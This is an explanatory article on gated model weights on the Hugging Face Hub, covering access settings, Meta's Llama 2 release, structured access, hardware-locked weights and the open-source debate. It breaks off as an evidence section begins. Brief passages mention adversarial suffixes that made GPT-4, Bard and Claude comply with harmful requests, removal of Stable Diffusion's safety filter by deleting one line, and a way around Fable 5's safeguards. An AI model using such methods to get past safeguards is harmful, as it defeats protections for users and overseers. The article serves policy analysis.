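# Gated Model Weights on Hugging Face

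## How a gated repository works

A gated repository is a page on the Hugging Face Hub, a website for sharing artificial intelligence models, whose files visitors can download only after requesting and receiving access. The files are usually model weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work. To request access, a visitor logs in, shares a username and email address with the model's author, and accepts the author's terms. By default, the Hub then grants access immediately, but an author can switch to manual approval and decide on each request. Meta gated its language model Llama 2 in July 2023, and many developers have since gated their own models. Gating is a middle option between keeping weights private and letting anyone download them, and people who study the release of AI models disagree about how much control it gives.

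### Weights, downloads and the Hub

A language model consists of a program and a very large table of numbers called weights, which are set by training. The program is fairly short. It turns text into numbers, combines them with the weights and turns the result back into text. Llama 2 came in sizes from 7 billion to 70 billion weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put its files at 1.56 terabytes, more than many laptops can store.

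Weights are ordinary files, so someone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without telling its developer, and can train it further, which changes how it behaves. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers and the user sends text through a website or a programming interface (API), so the developer can keep a log, block a request, close an account or withdraw the model. Leung (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, makes the same distinction between closed models, which customers reach only through a paid API, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. A gated model still counts as open-weight if the public can get access to its weights.

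The Hub belongs to Hugging Face, a company that three French entrepreneurs founded in New York in 2016, according to Taha (2026) in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*. Hugging Face says the Hub holds more than 3 million models. Each is stored in a repository, a folder that keeps its past versions and has a public page describing its contents. The chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face in September 2026, and Tech.eu (2026) reports in *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* that the deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that the Hub would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia hardware.

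### One request from start to finish

A new repository has no gate until its author adds one on the settings page. Visitors without access can then read the model's description and see the file names, but cannot open the files. Hugging Face's documentation, *Gated models*, describes the steps that follow.

The user first logs in or creates an account. They have to request access in a web browser and cannot do so through a download script. The page shows the author's terms and a button, and clicking the button shares the user's username and email address with the author. Access goes to individuals only, so each person in a laboratory who wants the files under their own account has to make a separate request.

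A single setting determines what happens after a user requests access. By default, approval is automatic, and the user gets the files immediately without anyone reading the form first. Under manual approval, the request waits in a queue until the author, or a script the author runs, accepts or rejects it. The word "gated" covers both settings, which is unfortunate because automatic approval keeps out only people who will not log in and click, while manual approval lets the author keep out anyone.

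The last step is downloading the files. In a browser, the user only has to be logged in. Most people who work with models fetch the files from a program instead, which has to present an access token, a string of characters that the user generates in the account settings and that serves as a password. The Hub matches the token to an account and checks whether that account has access. *How exactly Llama is accessed?*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, describes a failed download. A user tried to fetch the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, and the server returned a 403 error (the standard web code for "forbidden") with a message that the user was not in the "authorized list".

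### What the author can set

Users must share at least their username and email address. An author can add free text fields, checkboxes, dates, a list of countries, or a menu of custom options to the form. In Hugging Face's sample form, the user enters a company and a country, selects research, education or "other" as the purpose, and ticks a box promising non-commercial use. Authors can also change the form's heading and button text, for instance to warn that a decision will take two or three days.

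Behind the form the author has three lists, of pending, accepted and rejected users. The pending list stays empty unless the gate is on manual. The author can move people between lists at any time, and the moves have different effects:

- Rejecting a user closes the files to that user and rules out a second request.
- Cancelling an approval puts the old request back in the queue.
- Resetting a request also removes access, but the Hub emails the user and invites a fresh application, with the terms to accept again. This suits an author who has changed the terms.

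An author can download the record of access requests as a file with each user's name, email address, status and the times of request and review. Authors with many applicants can manage requests by script, and Hugging Face mentions some who grant access only after the user has paid elsewhere. With manual approval, authors can also grant access to people who never applied. If an organisation owns the repository, its administrators can require most of its members to apply too.

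Organisations on a paid plan can put several repositories behind one gate. Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* explains that a single approved request gives a user access to every model and dataset in the collection, including any the organisation adds later. This is convenient for the user, but the author may be approving access to models that do not exist yet.

The last tool blocks users in the European Union, for models whose licence rules out distribution there. The author switches it on with one line in the repository's metadata, and it works only on gated repositories. The Hub uses a user's IP address to estimate their location.

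### What the Hub checks

The Hub verifies very little of this. It checks that a request comes from a logged-in account and that a download comes from an account with access, by login or token. If the author has turned on the EU block, it also checks the IP address, which a user can change with a virtual private network. The company name, country, purpose and promise of non-commercial use are all self-reported. A user in Paris can choose Canada from the country menu, and the Hub would check their location only if the author had turned on the EU block.

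Under automatic approval, these declarations don't affect who gets access, though they may matter later as a record of what someone promised. Under manual approval, the author can check them by looking up an applicant's university page or asking for an institutional email address, but the Hub does none of this checking. In August 2026, for example, a user whom Meta had denied access to its image model SAM 3 appealed on the model's public discussion page (hallowheart, in *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*), naming a Chinese university and a research purpose, neither of which the Hub could verify for Meta.

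An author can block any user at any time and without notice, whichever kind of approval the gate uses, and the Hub then refuses that account's downloads. The author can't disable files the user has already downloaded, because they run without contacting the Hub. Only the licence still restricts how the user may use those files.

### The Llama 2 release

The release of Llama 2, under a licence dated 18 July 2023 (Meta, 2023), shows how a developer can approve applicants outside the Hub. Applicants first accepted the licence on Meta's own website. According to the instructions in Meta's *Llama 2* code repository, Meta then emailed approved applicants a signed link, which they pasted into a download script. The link expired after 24 hours or a certain number of downloads. This route did not involve Hugging Face. On the first day, Meta told people whose downloads had failed to delete their files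 and request a new link.

Users who preferred to download from the Hub still had to go through Meta's website first, then fill in a second, short form on the Hub. A surviving copy of the form from Meta's *Llama 2* model page has one checkbox. By ticking it, users agreed to share their name, email address and username with Meta and confirmed that Meta had already granted them access. Meta's *Access Llama 2 on Hugging Face* warned that the request would fail unless the email address on the Hub account matched the one on Meta's website. Approval took one or two days and gave access to all versions of the model. Intel's *How to Enable Hugging Face*, a guide for its customers, told readers to expect the email within one working day.

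Hugging Face gives Meta's release as its example of screening outside the Hub. The model's author leaves the gate set to manual approval, collects usernames elsewhere, and runs a script that accepts the ones that qualify. A manual setting therefore does not by itself make a gate selective. Meta announced that access on the Hub required prior approval and a matching email address. Whether Meta actually selected among applicants depended on how it handled the forms on its own website.

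The terms were generous in most respects. Under Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* a user could run, copy, modify and redistribute the weights without paying, and businesses could use them as well as researchers. The main restrictions were these:

- A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release needed a separate licence, which Meta could refuse.
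- Nobody could use the model or its output to improve another large language model. Meta relaxed this from Llama 3.1 onwards, on condition that the user credits Llama.
- An acceptable use policy ruled out a long list of activities, among them weapons development, malware, disinformation and practising law or medicine without a licence.
- A user who sued Meta, claiming that Llama 2 infringed their intellectual property, lost the licence.

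If a user broke the terms, Meta could end the agreement. The contract then required the user to stop using the weights and delete them, but Meta had no technical means of deleting them from the user's computer and no obvious way to find out whether the user had done so.

The right to redistribute matters most for the gate. Someone whom Meta had approved could lawfully pass the weights to someone who had never applied, as long as they included a copy of the agreement and a short copyright notice. The agreement also bound the recipient, since it applied to anyone who used the materials, whether or not they had clicked a button. But Meta would not have the recipient's name or email address, because the gate recorded only people who came to Meta's own pages.

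### Which models have a gate in late 2026

Meta still gates the Llama family. When Llama 4 came out, Hugging Face told users that they had to accept the licence on the model's page before they could access the weights. According to Meta's *Hugging Face* instructions for Llama, applicants fill in a form, wait for a review of their information that can take a few days, and then receive an email.

Black Forest Labs, a start-up that makes image generators, gates the "dev" version of its FLUX.2 model. The notice on the *FLUX.2-dev* page describes the repository as publicly accessible to those who accept the conditions, which suggests that approval is automatic. A user who clicks "Agree" accepts a non-commercial licence. The European Open Source AI Index, a catalogue of how open various models are, lists the weights as gated. In August 2026, Unsloth's *FLUX.2 dev* page was offering the same weights,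 unmodified, without a gate. Black Forest Labs also releases a small 4-billion-parameter relative, FLUX.2 klein, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use.

Google has also switched to Apache 2.0 with Gemma 4. Earlier Gemma models came with Google's own, more restrictive licence, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing*. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* page had the new licence and no access request.

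Several of the largest open-weight models have no gate either. The page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, showed no gate in November 2026. DeepSeek, also a Chinese developer, offered its V4.1 Flash model without a gate in October, under the very permissive MIT licence. Amazon's *Ergo*, a 598-billion-parameter model under Amazon's own licence, was also ungated in December.

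Some of these ungated models still come with conditions. The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page requires a company that sells access to language models to sign a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially if its group revenue exceeds $20 million in any twelve months. Products with more than 100 million monthly users must display the model's name. These clauses resemble Meta's 700-million-user rule, and Moonshot imposes them by publishing the licence next to the files. Developers can therefore attach terms to a model without a gate, but a gate also gives them a list of the accounts that accepted the terms and, under manual approval, lets them refuse access.

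## The case for gating as a middle step

### Where a gate fits between closed and open

A developer has more choices than publishing a model or keeping it private. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the AI systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access:

- Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system. Google kept its image generator Imagen this way.
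- Staged release: the developer widens access over a set period. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and studied possible harms in the meantime.
- Hosted access, which in this scheme means only a website or app, such as the one for the image generator Midjourney.
- API access, in which users' own programs send the requests, as with OpenAI's GPT-3.
- Downloadable: users get the weights, but the developer keeps back other parts, such as the training data.
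- Fully open: anyone can download every part, as with BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers built together.

Systems further down the list are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but their risks are harder for the developer to control. Solaiman sees dangers at both ends. Closed systems leave power with a few large companies, while open ones are also available to people who want to produce disinformation or fake images.

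None of Solaiman's six levels is a gated download. She treats gating as a further choice, which a developer can add to hosted, API or downloadable access but not to a fully open system. She uses "gating" to mean a selective process that blocks high-risk or unintended uses. Manual approval on the Hub can fit this description, but automatic approval doesn't because it doesn't select among applicants. In her terms, a model with automatic approval is close to public.

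She gives gated downloads only modest support, even though Hugging Face employed her and funded the paper. She was the company's head of global policy by the time of her 2025 talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*. She calls the gate unreliable as a technical mechanism because researchers share things with colleagues, and a developer can't see whether an approved user has lent out a password or sent the weights to someone else. She still considers it a guardrail because it puts some barrier in the way of sharing.

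A model can also be available without being usable. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani et al., 2025) divides practical access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (including interfaces, skills and permissions) and utility (such as whether the model handles the user's language).

A gate changes only technical usability. An approved user still needs the hardware. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 requires at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost $200,000 before servers. That expense probably keeps out many more people than Meta's form does. Utility also stays the same, because every approved user gets the same files. Under technical usability, Solaiman and colleagues list gating as one way to restrict users by age, country or region. They think such limits can protect minors and prevent some misuse, but also require collecting personal data and exclude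 whole populations from the benefits.

The gate also covers only the files. Other companies run Llama 3.1 on their own servers and sell access through an API, so someone who just wants to use the model doesn't have to ask Meta. People need the weights to study the model's internals, keep their data on their own machines or retrain the model, and some who retrain it will want to remove its safeguards.

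### How much risk a gate removes

*How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, adapts Solaiman's gradient and makes gated download a separate level. It rates each level, from 0 (fully closed) to 6 (fully open), for six kinds of risk on a five-point scale from low to high. The table gives the ratings for gated and ungated download and for the level before them, an API that gives researchers more insight into the model than ordinary users get.

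| Risk | Research API (level 3) | Gated download (level 4) | Non-gated download (level 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom: developers cut corners to keep up with rivals | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Malicious use | Medium | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Capabilities the developer did not foresee | Low | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Failure to comply with terms and safeguards | Low | Medium | Medium-high |
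| AI acting without human oversight | Low | Medium | Medium-high |
| Reinforcing bias | Medium-high | Medium | Medium |

Removing the gate raises three of the six ratings by one step each. Going from the API to a gated download raises five, two of them by two steps and one by three. By these ratings, a gated download is much closer to an ungated download than to an API, and Brammer describes the two download levels as only "marginally different" in risk.

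Brammer rates malicious use the same with or without a gate, because people who have the files need far less money and expertise to adapt a model for harm. A gate lets the developer trace who downloaded the model, but the weights can leak after the first download. Brammer therefore judges a gate's ability to prevent misuse or unauthorised release "likely limited", though a gate is better than no control.

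The race to the bottom gets a lower rating with a gate because a developer may be able to keep the model from competitors, who would otherwise have to match it. This reasoning assumes that one company takes nearly the whole market and that the gate keeps competitors out. Under automatic approval, however, a competitor's engineer needs only an account. The rating for compliance has a similar problem. Brammer credits gates with restricting access to "self-identified or vetted users", but requiring users to identify themselves doesn't keep anyone out.

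The ratings are judgements, not measurements. Brammer drew on interviews, a survey and a working group of people from AI companies, think tanks and universities, who revised the table over many rounds of debate. Where they had no data, they relied on the group's opinion. They knew of no study that had observed AI acting without human oversight. A one-step difference in ratings is little evidence of the size of an effect. An average gate may not be worth rating anyway, since developers use gates for several purposes and some work much better than others.

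### Terms and a record of users

The simplest purpose of gating is to make users notice the terms. Someone who had to accept a licence before downloading will find it harder to claim later that they didn't know about it, and automatic approval is enough for this. But the benefit is small because breaches are hard to detect and, as Solaiman points out, legal action takes time and money.

A better use for the list of users is to warn them about flaws. If a developer discovers a serious flaw a month after release, it can replace the model for everyone on an API, but with an ungated download it can only publish a notice and hope that people see it. Brammer points out that developers of fully open models can't identify the people still running a biased version, so they can't urge them to update. A gate gives the developer the email addresses of everyone who downloaded from its own page. Some will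 ignore the message, and people who got the files elsewhere won't receive it, but most users presumably don't want to run a faulty model. Being able to warn them may be the best argument for automatic approval, since it doesn't depend on stopping anyone dishonest.

### Time before a wide release

If a developer plans to publish a model anyway, a gate can also give them time to finish testing it or add safeguards. The gate only has to prevent leaks until that work is done, so a leak a year later would not harm the plan.

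Stability AI, a London start-up, tried something like this with its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. The *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* opened the model to researchers and promised a public release soon. Hugging Face hosted the weights for those who obtained access. ActuIA, a French AI news site, dates the announcement to 10 August and puts the number of researchers at about 1,000. Researchers had to ask for the files, according to a post by co-developer Patrick Esser that appears in The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website*. CDM, a music technology site, told readers they would need to submit academic credentials.

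The public release followed twelve days later, on 22 August. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two additions. One was a licence that made users responsible for ethical and legal use and had to accompany every copy of the model. The other was a safety classifier, on by default, that checks generated images and removes unwanted ones. The public also got slightly newer weights than the researchers, version 1.4 instead of 1.3.

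It is hard to tell how much the restricted stage contributed. Stability AI credited data from its beta tests and from the community, but more than 10,000 beta testers had already been making 1.7 million images a day. Users could easily adjust the classifier. The restricted stage also lasted only twelve days, while Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes several weeks and sometimes years.

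Solaiman writes that Stability AI first offered a hosted model and that the weights leaked twelve days later. Stability AI's two posts instead describe a planned release of the weights, first to researchers and then to the public, and don't mention a leak. In both accounts, the restricted period lasted less than two weeks.

### Exclusion by place

Some developers want to keep a model out of a country or region. The Hub lets them block European Union IP addresses, which turns away people who don't hide their location and allows the developers to say that they don't offer the files in the EU.

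Gating would not be enough for a government that wanted to keep a model from particular people. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes one such case. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

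Those were hosted models. A gate on the Hub doesn't establish a user's nationality either, and a developer that discovered it had admitted the wrong people could not disable the copies they had downloaded.

### Choosing who may download

Manual approval offers the most control, provided that the author checks applicants. Brammer cites Meta's 2022 language model OPT-175B as an example of a gated download. Meta also restricted access to the first LLaMA model in February 2023. It promised to decide case by case and to admit academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories, under a non-commercial research licence. The weights leaked about a week after Meta began taking requests.

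Despite that failure, there is a reasonable argument for giving the weights only to selected users. Some research requires the weights and can't be done through an API, but publishing them makes them available to everyone. A developer that admits fifty laboratories can check who they are, ask how they will store the files, and call them if something goes wrong. Each laboratory also has a reputation to lose. None of this is practical with a hundred thousand users. The protection therefore comes from admitting few users and checking them, and the Hub's form is just a convenient way to deliver the files.

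Choosing who gets access creates problems even when nobody leaks anything. Solaiman and colleagues note that a developer must decide who deserves access, and that choosing people by their field of expertise may exclude unforeseen contributions. The developer also decides which outsiders may examine its product, and could favour friendly ones.

### Proposals for verified download

The leading parties to the American dispute over open-weight models in 2026 mostly argued about remedies other than gating. The dispute grew in July, around the release of Kimi K3. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions on Chinese developers of open-weight models.

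Twenty-five organisations replied in an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They accepted that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but opposed a ban and warned against "premature restrictions". The signatories included Hugging Face, which runs the gates, and Meta and Black Forest Labs, which use them. But the letter does not propose gating as an answer to the risks, and it defines open-weight models as ones that anyone can download.

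Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also opposed a ban. He asked for controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale copying of American models' outputs, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* similarly suggests requiring models to pass safety tests before they enter the market. These tests are conditions on the model, not on the person downloading it. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that an American ban on dangerous models could reach the platforms that host them, including Hugging Face. If so, a law could presumably also require those platforms to check their users.

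*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes leaving most models open. For models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value, it suggests "verified-access programs" that allow only credentialed researchers to download the weights. Its precedents are dbGaP, an American archive of genetic studies, and UK Biobank, which holds health data from British volunteers. Both vet their users and expect them to protect the data. Other researchers could work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can experiment without receiving the weights.

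This is much stricter than the Hub's own gate. Özcan and colleagues accept that such a scheme would need continued spending on staff and monitoring, and that some future models may be too dangerous to release at any level. They repeat the idea in Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, adding that access rules from medicine would need careful redesign for AI. One difficulty is that genetic records are useful mainly to specialists, while a capable model is useful to almost anyone, so an approved researcher would know many more people who wanted a copy.

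## Two objections: too little control, and too much

Researchers who favour structured access think a gate leaves the developer with too little control over a model. They can criticise automatic approval more easily than manual approval, because it lets in everyone who asks. Open-source advocates think a gate gives the developer too much control, especially with manual approval, which lets the developer refuse requests.

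### What structured access means

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers let people use a model without giving them a copy of it. He defines structured access as an interaction between an AI system and its user that the developer controls by technical and often bureaucratic means. The controls should prevent harmful use, whether intended or not, and keep the user from getting around them by modifying the system or building a similar one.

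Shevlane starts from the fact that model weights are both information and a tool. Someone who has the file can read and copy it, and can also run it on a suitable computer. A developer who controls only the information has to decide how much of it to release, and Shevlane thinks no amount permits the good uses while preventing the bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot by Microsoft researchers. They worried that its replies were often offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model until they found substitute code online, after which they could use it for anything.

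Shevlane has two further worries about handing over information, and both apply directly to a gated download. Recipients can pass the information on, and the developer can't later take it back. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane's post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, connects the second worry with the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they become apparent.

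The closest equivalent to a gate in his 2022 paper is software that a developer sends to a select group, perhaps with a licence key that expires. He considers this a possible control but expects it to be less secure than keeping the model on a server, and the developer cannot directly monitor what the recipients do.

### Hosted access and gated downloads compared

The table compares hosted access with the Hub's two kinds of gate.

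| | Hosted access | Automatic approval | Manual approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Whoever the developer allows | Anyone who logs in and submits the form | Whoever the author accepts |
| Can the developer monitor use? | Yes | No | No |
| Can the developer correct the model? | Yes, for everyone at once | Only in new downloads | Only in new downloads |
| Can the developer withdraw access? | Yes | Only from people who have not yet downloaded | Only from people who have not yet downloaded |
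| Can users alter the model? | Only as the developer permits | Yes | Yes |

The two gates differ only in who gets access. Once a user has downloaded the files, having checked every applicant gives an author no more technical control than having checked nobody.

A developer who hosts a model can also allow some uses and not others. Shevlane describes how OpenAI sorted uses of GPT-3 into ones it considered generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, ones it banned, such as spam, and ones it would judge case by case, such as writing social media posts. OpenAI could see the requests and block anyone who broke the rules. An author with a manual gate can ask applicants about their purpose, but can't check how they use the weights after downloading them.

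Correcting a model is harder than correcting other software, even when the author has every user's email address. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, point out that people usually want a software update because it fixes something that could hurt them. But a safety update to a model often removes something the model could do before. For example, a user who wants to make nude art with an image generator has a reason to keep the old version. The warning emails that gating allows will therefore work best for flaws that bother the users themselves.

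A downloaded model can be very easy to alter. Seger and colleagues report that users could remove Stable Diffusion's safety filter by deleting one line of code. Retraining a downloaded model for a harmful purpose takes more skill, as well as data and computing power, but nobody supervises it. If a developer instead offers retraining through an API, it can inspect the data first.

Access to one model's weights can also help people attack models whose weights were never released. Researchers used Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 to generate strings of characters that, when added to a harmful request, made those models comply. The same method worked on the hosted models GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Llama 2 was gated, but Meta could not see or stop this use of the weights.

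### The June 2026 withdrawal

A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did when an American order made it switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Amazon's cloud division, which also sold access to the models, said Anthropic had asked it to cut off "all users in all regions" (LBC, 2026). The programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute and got its last reply shortly before 9:59 p.m., a little over four and a half hours after the order.

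Access then returned in stages. On 27 June, Constantin (2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*) reported that the government would let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a trusted group while Fable 5 stayed unavailable. The government lifted the limits on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and customers began to regain access the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

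Anthropic could have closed a gated repository just as quickly, but only to people who had not yet downloaded the files.

This may not count in favor of hosted access, because a developer who can switch off a model for hundreds of millions of people can be forced to do so for a bad reason. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. It believed the government was reacting to a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, which revealed software flaws that other public models could also find.

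### What GovAI researchers want from a gate

Seger, who worked at GovAI, and colleagues support some gated downloads. They define a gated download as one that a developer offers only to specific people or groups, so their argument concerns manual approval. Their paper calls any model that is publicly accessible at no cost "open-source", which would include a model that anyone can get by filling in a form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly puts Llama 4, which Meta gates, at the same level of access as DeepSeek R1.

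The weights would go to auditors who need to retrain a model to test it, to trusted research partners, and to some companies building products. The developer would first have to vet each recipient, as banks do under "know-your-customer" rules, and record the recipient's proposed use, past activities and source of funding. Where feasible, each copy would carry its own fingerprint. Researchers would receive the weights only if their work required them, since every extra copy increases the risk of a leak.

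Seger and colleagues suggest that an independent body could decide who gets access, to keep developers from favouring friendly auditors. They name the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce as a candidate.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, a 2023 GovAI paper, Bucknall and Trager use "gated" differently, to describe models such as GPT-4 that people could reach only through a chatbot or an API. They recommend that developers build better APIs for researchers, let them retrain models, and keep old versions available so that others can repeat the work.

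Bucknall and Trager's own evidence somewhat weakens the case for hosted access. They collected 66 papers on AI safety and recorded how the researchers had accessed the models they studied. Nineteen papers were about alignment, which aims to make models behave as their users want, and 25 were about interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. None of these 44 papers relied on an API alone. The researchers mostly used open-source models or ones their own organisations had built. Of the 15 papers that tested how models behave, 5 used only an API. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager that interpretability work might someday be possible through an API, "but it's not true yet".

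These figures are from 2023, and APIs may have improved since. But if developers had offered only hosted access then, only the companies whose models needed checking could have done much of this research. That is a good argument for letting outsiders download weights, with or without a gate.

### Locking weights to approved hardware

A newer proposal would let developers hand over the files and still keep some control. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes the Weight Custody Manifest, which the security company OPAQUE released in September 2026. The customer receives encrypted weights, and can run them only after getting a key:

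1. The customer's machine asks a key server for a challenge, a code that works only once.
2. The machine's processor, and its graphics chip if required, return a signed statement that includes the challenge and identifies the program that is running.
3. The key server checks that the signatures are valid and recent, and that nobody has revoked them.
4. If everything matches the developer's conditions, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only that running program can open. Otherwise it sends nothing.

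The developer can also withdraw access later. If the system worked as intended, a file that a customer passed to someone else would be useless without a key. This would give the developer some of the control over downloaded models that Shevlane wanted. He had already listed encrypted weights among the ways to protect a model that runs on a user's own hardware, though he called the whole effort "an uphill struggle".

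OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers in commercial data centres, but the public demonstration runs the key server and the customer's side in one ordinary Python program, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the logic of the code but skip the cryptographic check of the graphics chip. Pogorelec notes that the key server also can't detect when an attacker is using a signing key extracted from a chip, and researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips.

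Even a finished version would probably suit companies with the right servers better than the Hub's ordinary users. Many of those users want to run a model on any machine they own and change it as they like, which this system is designed to prevent.

### The open-source objection

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, requires that people be able to use an open-source AI system without asking permission. Its older definition for software has ten criteria, which Seger and colleagues summarise as including free access to the source code, permission to make modified versions, and no discrimination against particular groups or fields of use. The Open Source Initiative said it was false and misleading for Meta to describe Llama 2 as open source.

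That dispute was about Llama 2's licence, but a model can have an open licence and still be gated. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of Swiss models, describes weights released under the Apache 2.0 licence behind a gate that records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. Anyone who has passed the gate may repost the weights elsewhere without a gate. Whether Apertus counts as open source therefore depends on whether one judges it by its licence or by its download page.

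The objection that nobody should need permission applies much more strongly to manual approval than to automatic approval, where the request is a formality. Running a manual gate more carefully doesn't answer it, because the objection is to an author choosing who gets access at all.

Advocates can also object that a gate requires users to tell the author who they are, whereas anyone can download an ungated public model without an account. A journalist investigating a company's model would have to notify the company first. People who see weights as a kind of publication can add the free-speech argument that readers don't have to give a publisher their names before opening a book. Shevlane's point that weights are also a tool weakens this comparison, since weights, unlike a book, can be used to write scam emails in bulk. Under automatic approval, a user could avoid the problem by signing up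 with a throwaway email address, but if many people do that, the author's record is of little use.

Gates also make research harder to repeat. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports experiments on 22 open-weight models, some of them adapted for medicine. The Qwen3 and Mistral models were ungated, but several models from or based on the Llama and Gemma families required an access request. The researchers published their code but not the weights, so anyone repeating the whole study has to get access through each gate separately. If a model's owner has since closed the gate or rejected that person's request, an exact repetition may be impossible.

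Users complain about this, but it is hard to say how often it delays them. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on the Hub, counted 85 discussions about permission to access models and 5 about licensing terms. Forum counts exaggerate problems because people rarely post when a download works. Still, gating seems to trouble ordinary users more than the licences that the Open Source Initiative has criticised.

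The last complaint is that an author can refuse people without giving a reason. Seger and colleagues quote Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, who defended the public release of Stable Diffusion by saying that the alternative was "a centralized, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". He was arguing against closed models, and his own company had first restricted the weights to researchers, but the worry applies to any gate where one company decides who may examine its product.

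### How each side answers the other

Shevlane replies that open release spreads power less than its supporters think. A person who downloads a model can use it but has no say over how others do. The people who benefit most may also be those who already had power. If handcuffs became widely available, he argues, the police would still be the ones making arrests, and an employee can't turn a workplace surveillance system on the boss. He would rather governments or independent bodies set the rules for access. He also suggests a structured-access equivalent of Hugging Face, which would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who may use which capabilities. It would help university laboratories that can't afford to host their own models.

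This is a fair reply to the claim that downloads democratise AI. It is less helpful to a researcher whom a developer has just refused access, unless an independent body can hear an appeal.

Open-source advocates can answer that hosted access is worse than gated weights for privacy and reliability. A gate records that someone downloaded a model, while a hosting company can record everything they ask the model. Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards.

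The June withdrawal also strengthened the case for downloads. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that it made users around the world lose trust in American AI companies, even after the government reversed its decision. Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". Palantir has products to sell, but its point is sound. A hospital that has built its records system on a hosted model risks losing access to the model overnight. Holding the weights removes that risk, even if the hospital had to pass a gate to get them.

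### Whether to tighten the gate or remove it

Neither side has much reason to expect a mass gate to stop someone determined to misuse a model. Seger and colleagues say that a malicious user won't be very concerned about breaching a licence. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. An advocate of open source can accept this and conclude that the form burdens honest people and achieves little.

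Structured-access researchers would vet applicants properly or keep the model on a server, while open-source advocates would remove the gate. Which approach is better depends mostly on how dangerous the model is. Seger and colleagues direct their warning at highly capable models and say that open-sourcing has so far done more good than harm for most software and AI, so they have little reason to want a gate on a small translation model. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the inconvenience of requesting access seems a weak reason to let everyone download it. A gate with automatic approval would still let anyone who requests access download it.

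## What the evidence shows about leaks, copies, tracing and refused users

### How many downloads go through a gate

How much these objections matter depends partly on how often people encounter gated models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers downloads from the Hub between June 2020 and August 2025. Four of the nine authors work for Hugging Face, and the team used the company's internal logs because the public figures cover only the past 30 days. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models that account for 97.6% of all downloads.

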